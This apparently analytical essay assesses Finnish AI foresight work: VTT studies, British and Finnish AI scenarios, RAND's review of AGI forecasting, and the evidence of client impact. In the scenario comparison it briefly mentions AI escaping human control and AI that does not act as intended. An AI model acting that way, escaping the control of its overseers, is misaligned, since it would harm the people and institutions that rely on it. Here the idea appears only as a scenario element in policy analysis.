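Doctors lose the records and the AI tool within minutes. Staff switch to paper, ask patients what medicines they take, and postpone planned operations. Ambulances go to neighbouring hospitals, but these soon fill up or turn out to use the same provider. By the afternoon the failure affects livelihoods as well as health, because the benefits agency can't check claims and the next day's payments won't go out. Households without savings then have trouble buying food. The agency's website is down, so people look for news on social media, where someone claims hackers have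 published everyone's medical records. The login system works again the next day, but some patients no longer trust the hospital with their data.

AI makes this worse mainly by removing the fallback. A hospital that has used the tool for five years may no longer employ anyone who is used to triaging a full waiting room without it. Keeping a second copy of the records with another provider would prevent most of this chain of events. A threshold of, say, one hour for records and two days for benefit payments would show which copy to pay for first.

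The Interior Ministry is worried about the same kind of event. Its national risk assessment of November 2026, as described in Demokraatti's *Riskiarvio* (2026), concludes that the most dangerous case is a build-up of crises with knock-on effects across many functions. According to the assessment, Finland could cope fairly easily with a couple of separate crises.

### The British scenarios and their replacement

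The British government has made AI scenarios with the same end date, 2030, and has already had to replace them. Its Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and runs a foresight team, built the first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense. The experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept five. The office did not publish the set until April 2025.

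The new set followed in June 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) attributes the update to far more capable AI, growth in investment and use, and shifts in geopolitics. In March 2024, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, with a success rate of around 50%. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate. The office rewrote all the evidence behind its uncertainties but kept the uncertainties almost unchanged, apart from giving job losses their own category.

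| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, little growth, job losses in certain sectors, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Wider use, modest growth, considerable job losses, many harms hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom, many new jobs, people still involved in most tasks |
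| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses, people out of most tasks, profits mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from AI that does not act as intended |

The Finnish workshops met in the spring of 2024, when that software figure was still about 4 minutes, so their starting point is as outdated as the first British one. None of the four Finnish summaries mentions large-scale job losses, although AI Boom has winners and losers. AI escapes human control in only one of them, AI Doom, where it is a weapon, whereas the danger in Take-Off comes from general-purpose systems.

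The British scenarios leave out any response by the British government, so a ministry can add its own policy to each and see how it fares. The Finnish scenarios already include what happens to Finland. AI Boom, for example, assumes that Finnish companies become good at applying AI, so a ministry can't use it to test whether they would.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and both sets carry the caveat that the real future may mix elements of several scenarios. The caveat is reasonable, but it makes the sets almost impossible to prove wrong, because nearly any outcome is some mixture of boom, rivalry, disappointment and war.

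### Scenarios of AI and scenarios of society

A few months after the 2024 set came out, Veli Virmajoki of the University of Turku and Mika-Petri Laakkonen of Oulu University of Applied Sciences criticised this way of working in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024). They argue that nobody can understand what a technology will do without also asking what kind of world it will arrive in. Their example is the atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, at the end of a world war. If the science had been ready in the early 1930s, the same weapon would have appeared during the Great Depression and the rise of Hitler. States might have used it early, or fear of it might have prevented the war.

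Their remedy is a "dual approach" in which researchers write one set of scenarios for AI and another for the context, which can be the whole world or a single organisation, and then "inject" each AI scenario into each context. The drawback is the amount of work, since four scenarios of each kind make 16 combinations to think through. The bomb example also can't prove that the method works, because nobody can observe a history that didn't happen. The two researchers acknowledge this objection and reply that careful thought experiments are still useful.

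The 2024 set does only part of what they ask. It drew on existing scenarios of the world, but it ties each AI future to one society. Fast progress appears only with renewed cooperation between states, and great-power rivalry only with slow productivity growth or a world on the brink of war. By mid-2026 the Government Office for Science was describing dramatic advances in AI together with competing spheres of influence led by the United States and China. A dual approach would have included this combination of AI Boom's progress and Digital Empires' rivalry from the start.

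The critical functions study has the opposite weakness. It describes society in detail, but in the published summaries AI is a single growing dependence, with no fast, slow or failed version. The hospital example shows what injection would add. In Slow Burn, the hospital uses AI for a few tasks, and its staff can carry on through a one-day outage. In Transformation Economy, machines do most of the work, and the same outage could close the emergency department. Officials wouldn't have to write the missing AI scenarios themselves, because the Finnish government (Valtioneuvosto) could combine the British ones with its existing scenarios of Finland's future operating environment, which all the ministries prepared together.

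### What RAND's reviewers would ask for

A second critique comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for predicting AGI, defined mainly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. They consider the field immature because few forecasts have reached their dates, so nobody knows which forecasters to trust, and because the influential forecasting models have had little independent testing.

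Sarma and colleagues defend scenario work on one point, its lack of probabilities. They point out that defence planners don't wait for agreed odds before preparing for an attack. Planners choose cases that are plausible and serious and that nobody is ready for. By that standard, the most useful of the four Finnish scenarios may be the one Finnish companies have prepared for least, whatever its probability.

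Their other demands are harder to meet. They want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but Microsoft's part in the 2024 scenarios makes this difficult. They also want "reassessment triggers", observable events after which planners must revise their assumptions. Their examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or doing more than half of AI research. The published 2024 scenarios contain no such triggers, so a company that bought a workshop that year has no agreed way to tell when its action plan is out of date.

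The critical functions study does better because it calls for continuous review and a permanent body to carry it out, but its 20-year horizon is still a problem. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power put AGI in the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median year of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but it predates most of the recent progress. If the earlier dates are roughly right, AI will change in kind halfway through the period, and a trend of growing dependence will be a poor guide to the second half. The proposed time limits on outages would need their own triggers, which could include a hospital giving AI a task that none of its remaining staff can do.

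## What ministries and companies did with the work

A client can commission a foresight study, cite it, or change a decision because of it. A commission is easy to prove because the publisher usually names the client in the opening pages. A citation shows that someone at least opened the report. A changed decision is much harder to prove because that requires knowing what the client would have done without the study.

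VTT's best documented cases are commissions and joint projects. None of them comes with public evidence that the client changed a decision.

| Work | Client or partner | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial internet assessment, 2015 | Prime Minister's Office | Commissioned |
| Proposal for continuous foresight, 2015 | Prime Minister's Office | Commissioned; the government now works in a similar way |
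| Overview of AI and Finnish skills, 2018–2019 | Prime Minister's Office | Commissioned |
| Critical functions study, 2025–2026 | Prime Minister's Office | Commissioned |
| Technology radars | Hartwall, Metsä Group | Commissioned; VTT reports a roadmap at Hartwall and 14 business visions at Metsä Group |
| Futures of urban living | KONE | Joint project; VTT reports that staff practised using the results |

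### Two studies for the Prime Minister's Office

The industrial internet is a network of machines, sensors and services that continuously produce data, which companies can use to anticipate and automate work. The Prime Minister's Office made it one of its leading research topics and ordered an assessment from VTT, Aalto University and the research institute ETLA. The team had to summarize the background, develop scenarios and assess impact, identify Finland's strengths and weaknesses, and make recommendations.

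In *Finland—The Silicon Valley of Industrial Internet* (2015), Ailisto, Mäntylä and colleagues see the greatest potential in new markets rather than in efficiency. One of their examples is Rolls-Royce, which charges for its aircraft engines by the hour of use. Ailisto later made the same argument about AI. According to the 2015 paper's summary, investment, jobs and tax revenue will fall if Finland and its companies cling to old practices, and rise if they use the industrial internet fully. These two futures are closer to a sales pitch than to a set of scenarios, because nobody would choose the first and the second assumes that Finland follows the researchers' advice.

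The team wanted Finland to become the "Silicon Valley" of the field by 2020. It made fifteen recommendations for getting there, including a coordinator for the whole effort, a 5% obligation for innovative public procurement, clearer rules on who owns data, adult education, and an environment for rapid testing. State Secretary Olli-Pekka Heinonen signed the introduction, but the report carries the government's standard disclaimer that the content does not necessarily represent its view, so commissioning the report doesn't show that the government agreed with it. The 2026 critical functions study has a similar disclaimer, according to Jarmala.

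The other 2015 study concerned foresight itself. Once every electoral term, the Finnish government gives Parliament a Report on the Future, which looks 10 to 20 years ahead. The Prime Minister's Office wanted better dialogue between the government and Parliament about the report. In *Miten edistää hallituksen ja eduskunnan välistä tulevaisuusdialogia?*, VTT's Dufva and Ahlqvist (2015) argued that the difficulty was in collecting scattered knowledge about the future, presenting it clearly and getting people to use it at the right time, rather than in any shortage of knowledge.

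In 2013, heavy criticism of the part of the report led by the philosopher Pekka Himanen partly overshadowed the rest. Officials had also collected citizens' views online but could not combine them with material from other stages. Dufva and Ahlqvist proposed replacing such one-off projects with a continuous loop, supported by tools for monitoring, analysis, discussion and action.

They also warned about how governments involve outsiders. Officials sometimes fix both the topic and the process in advance, so participants can do little more than approve the outcome. In other cases, including most of VTT's own studies, a small group of experts has more say over the content but seldom over the method. Open participation gives citizens influence over both, but somebody then has to fit many conflicting discussions into one decision.

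Dufva and Ahlqvist describe a 2014 report from the Prime Minister's Office that had already proposed continuous foresight, so the idea did not originate with VTT. The report also proposed eight measures, several of which were in use by the time Dufva and Ahlqvist wrote.

### The national AI programmes

Minister of Economic Affairs Mika Lintilä launched a national AI programme in May 2017 to make Finland a leader in applying AI. The programme's final report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence*, came out in June 2019, five months after the VTT-led overview of AI. The steering group and secretariat wrote the report, which lists eleven key actions. Neither its preface nor its proposals for the following 12 months mention VTT.

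In the preface, the programme's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, and his deputy, Ilona Lundström, stress the value of an "overall picture" of Finnish AI. The Finnish title of VTT's overview contains the same expression, so the phrase seems to come from VTT's work. But Ala-Pietilä and Lundström write that the programme produced this picture by building a "network of networks". More than 100 experts worked in the programme's sub-groups, and VTT's ideas could have reached the programme through them without being cited.

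The 2015 and 2019 proposals both include test environments, training for adults and clearer rules on data. VTT and its partners may have influenced the later list, but these ideas were common enough that many advisers would have suggested them. The repetition suggests that these issues were still unresolved in 2019.

VTT had a more definite role in the successor programme, Artificial Intelligence 4.0, which Lintilä set up in November 2020 to speed up the use of AI, mainly in manufacturing. Its three-person secretariat consisted of Riikka Virkkunen of VTT, one person from the ministry and one from Business Finland, the state's innovation funding agency. The first interim report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0* (2021), lists the preparatory material: a digitalisation strategy for industry facilitated by the firm MDI, an interview study, and a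 study of how companies could create value from data. It does not attribute any of these to VTT. Virkkunen's position probably gave VTT more influence over the programme than a citation would have, but it doesn't show whether anyone used VTT's foresight.

The 2015 vision was for Finland to become the Silicon Valley of the industrial internet by 2020. In its interim report of December 2021, the steering group listed relatively low digital investment and slow renewal in small and medium-sized firms among the country's particular problems. It considered most of the 2019 recommendations still relevant, but said public and private organisations had widely implemented them.

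### The government's own scenarios and risk assessment

The 2025 Government Report on the Future comes closest to what Dufva and Ahlqvist had in mind. All the ministries prepared it together as part of their officials' normal duties, according to the first of its two parts, Valtioneuvosto's *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (2025). They identified 26 drivers of change and then 14 critical uncertainties, including the European Union, Russia, technology and migration. They gave each uncertainty several possible developments up to 2045 and combined these into four scenarios, in which the world cooperates, technology giants dominate, the world splits into blocs, or the world breaks apart. About 300 people also took part in 40 discussions of their hopes and worries.

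The process includes monitoring, analysis and discussion, and the report proposes actions that make sense whichever scenario comes true. These are the four activities in VTT's 2015 model, and the government says the work laid a foundation for continuous foresight. But almost any competent foresight process has similar parts. The government also says the ministries worked together because Parliament had asked for it, and lists only the Prime Minister's Office and eleven ministries as authors. The evidence shows that the process resembles VTT's model, but not that VTT influenced it. If VTT's advice did help, it helped the government do this task without an outside supplier.

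VTT's work is even harder to find in the national risk assessment of November 2026, which the Interior Ministry compiled with other authorities and organisations, according to Demokraatti. The timing would have allowed the ministry to use the critical functions study, whose findings VTT and Hanken published in late August 2026. Sisäministeriö's *Kansallista riskiarviota 2026 valmistelevan työryhmän asettaminen* (2025), the decision appointing the working group, scheduled the project from August 2025 to 30 October 2026. One of the project's two tasks was a risk assessment for protecting critical infrastructure, a subject close to VTT and Hanken's.

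Some of the assessment's content also resembles VTT's work. Suomenmaa's *Kansallinen riskiarvio tuo esiin datakeskuksiin liittyvän terroriuhan* (2026) reports that the assessment covers a terrorist threat to data centres and an increase in cyberattacks due to AI. Veli-Pekka Kivimäki of the Finnish Security and Intelligence Service described an accelerating race between attackers and defenders, much as VTT's 2024 trend report had. But neither news story mentions VTT, and an intelligence service that watches constant Russian cyberattacks probably didn't need VTT's work to reach this view. The assessment also leaves concrete measures to each branch of government, so even a citation of VTT in it would not show that anyone had changed a decision.

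### KONE and the corporate guidebook

The evidence of how companies used VTT's foresight work comes mostly from VTT itself. *Guidebook for organising*, which VTT published in 2024, advises companies on how to run their own foresight. Business Finland funded the project behind it, and KONE was one of eight industry partners. VTT is writing about a service it sells, with examples from companies it works with, for readers who might become customers. The examples may still be accurate, but failures are less likely to appear.

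KONE already had a foresight unit that works with its strategy department and business lines. The company wanted to understand the future of urban living and to draw on its experts around the world. VTT contributed its foresight tools and research expertise.

The project team first used VTT's radar to identify the main forces changing city life, and international experts checked the selection. Participants from different business lines then looked for related trends, discussed what they meant and worked out the implications for KONE. People from outside the company, including end users, joined some of the workshops.

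To make the results easy to use, the organisers encouraged participants to connect the findings to their current work. The workshops also included practice in using the material for upcoming presentations and conversations with customers. Participants therefore tried using the results before the project ended, which was a sensible precaution against the reports going unread.

VTT lists the outcomes for KONE as a broader understanding of possible futures, stronger foresight skills across the company, new insights for marketing, topics for research collaboration, and better internal networks. These are plausible and useful, and they show that KONE's staff worked with the results rather than only commissioning them. However, VTT does not name any decision that followed, such as a change to a product, investment or strategy, and its account does not mention AI.

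VTT's guidebook describes how two other companies use foresight. The tractor maker Valtra uses it mainly to support a technology roadmap, which affects its long-term budgets. Ponsse, which makes forest machines, rewrote its scenarios after events such as the war in Ukraine. Both examples concern the companies' own foresight, though an external partner, which VTT does not name, helps Ponsse's executives.

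### A European network

The best documented European case on digital technology is EIT ICT Labs, a publicly funded initiative to promote innovation in information and communication technology. More than 100 industry partners supported its foresight work, which was meant to assess the future of the field, build scenarios and spot disruptions early. The network held workshops, did in-depth studies and wrote white papers, and partners in different countries could share their findings on an online platform.

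The network ended up with a shared vision. According to VTT, small and medium-sized companies gained the most tangible benefit, because they could not have afforded complex foresight tools on their own. VTT based its account on two articles from 2014 and 2015 by researchers outside the guidebook's team, and does not say what it did in the network, if anything. The case is evidence that shared foresight can help small firms, but not that VTT's foresight influenced the European Commission or any other EU client.

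### Reports left in desks

In the 2024 press release on his appointment, VTT research professor Arho Suominen said that many Finnish companies and public bodies do strategic foresight, but that it fails if decision-makers "just file the reports away in their desks". He wanted owners and investors to challenge companies on how they prepare for the future. Kalle Kantola, then head of VTT's foresight area, added in the same release that even excellent research data is not enough if nobody uses it. Dufva and Ahlqvist had described much the same problem in government eight years earlier.

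Nobody knows how common the problem is, partly because companies rarely measure what foresight does for them. Suominen and three colleagues discuss why companies rarely measure this in a chapter of the guidebook. Foresight may look 10 to 50 years ahead, while companies often focus on the next quarter or at most the next five years. In a large multinational, the results also depend on many units, projects and decisions. Foresight can matter just as much when it leads a company not to do something.

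Suppose a lift maker reads that cities will build fewer towers and cancels a new high-speed model. If demand does fall, the company has avoided a loss that will never appear in its accounts. It might have cancelled the model anyway because interest rates had risen.

VTT cites a 2018 study of 70 European multinationals by René Rohrbeck and M. E. Kum, which found that companies with more mature foresight also performed better. VTT warns that this does not show that foresight improved performance. Profitable companies can more easily afford a foresight unit, and well-run companies may be good at both foresight and business.

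Suominen and his colleagues suggest that companies track what they put into foresight, such as staff, spending and senior managers' time, and three results: success stories, changes in attitude, and the number and type of decisions "based on or validated by foresight". The count of decisions is the most useful of these, but "validated by" is too broad. A manager who has already decided to build a factory can find a trend report that supports the plan, and the company would then count the decision as validated. Counting success stories has a similar flaw, because nobody is asked to record failures.

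A client could better judge a study's effect by writing down its plans before the study starts and comparing them with what it does afterwards. This would exclude decisions the client had already made, but not the influence of other events in the meantime. Outsiders would probably still not see the result. In one construction project in the guidebook, several companies jointly drafted five scenarios for entering a new market, but each then considered its strategy internally and did not openly share that stage even with the others.
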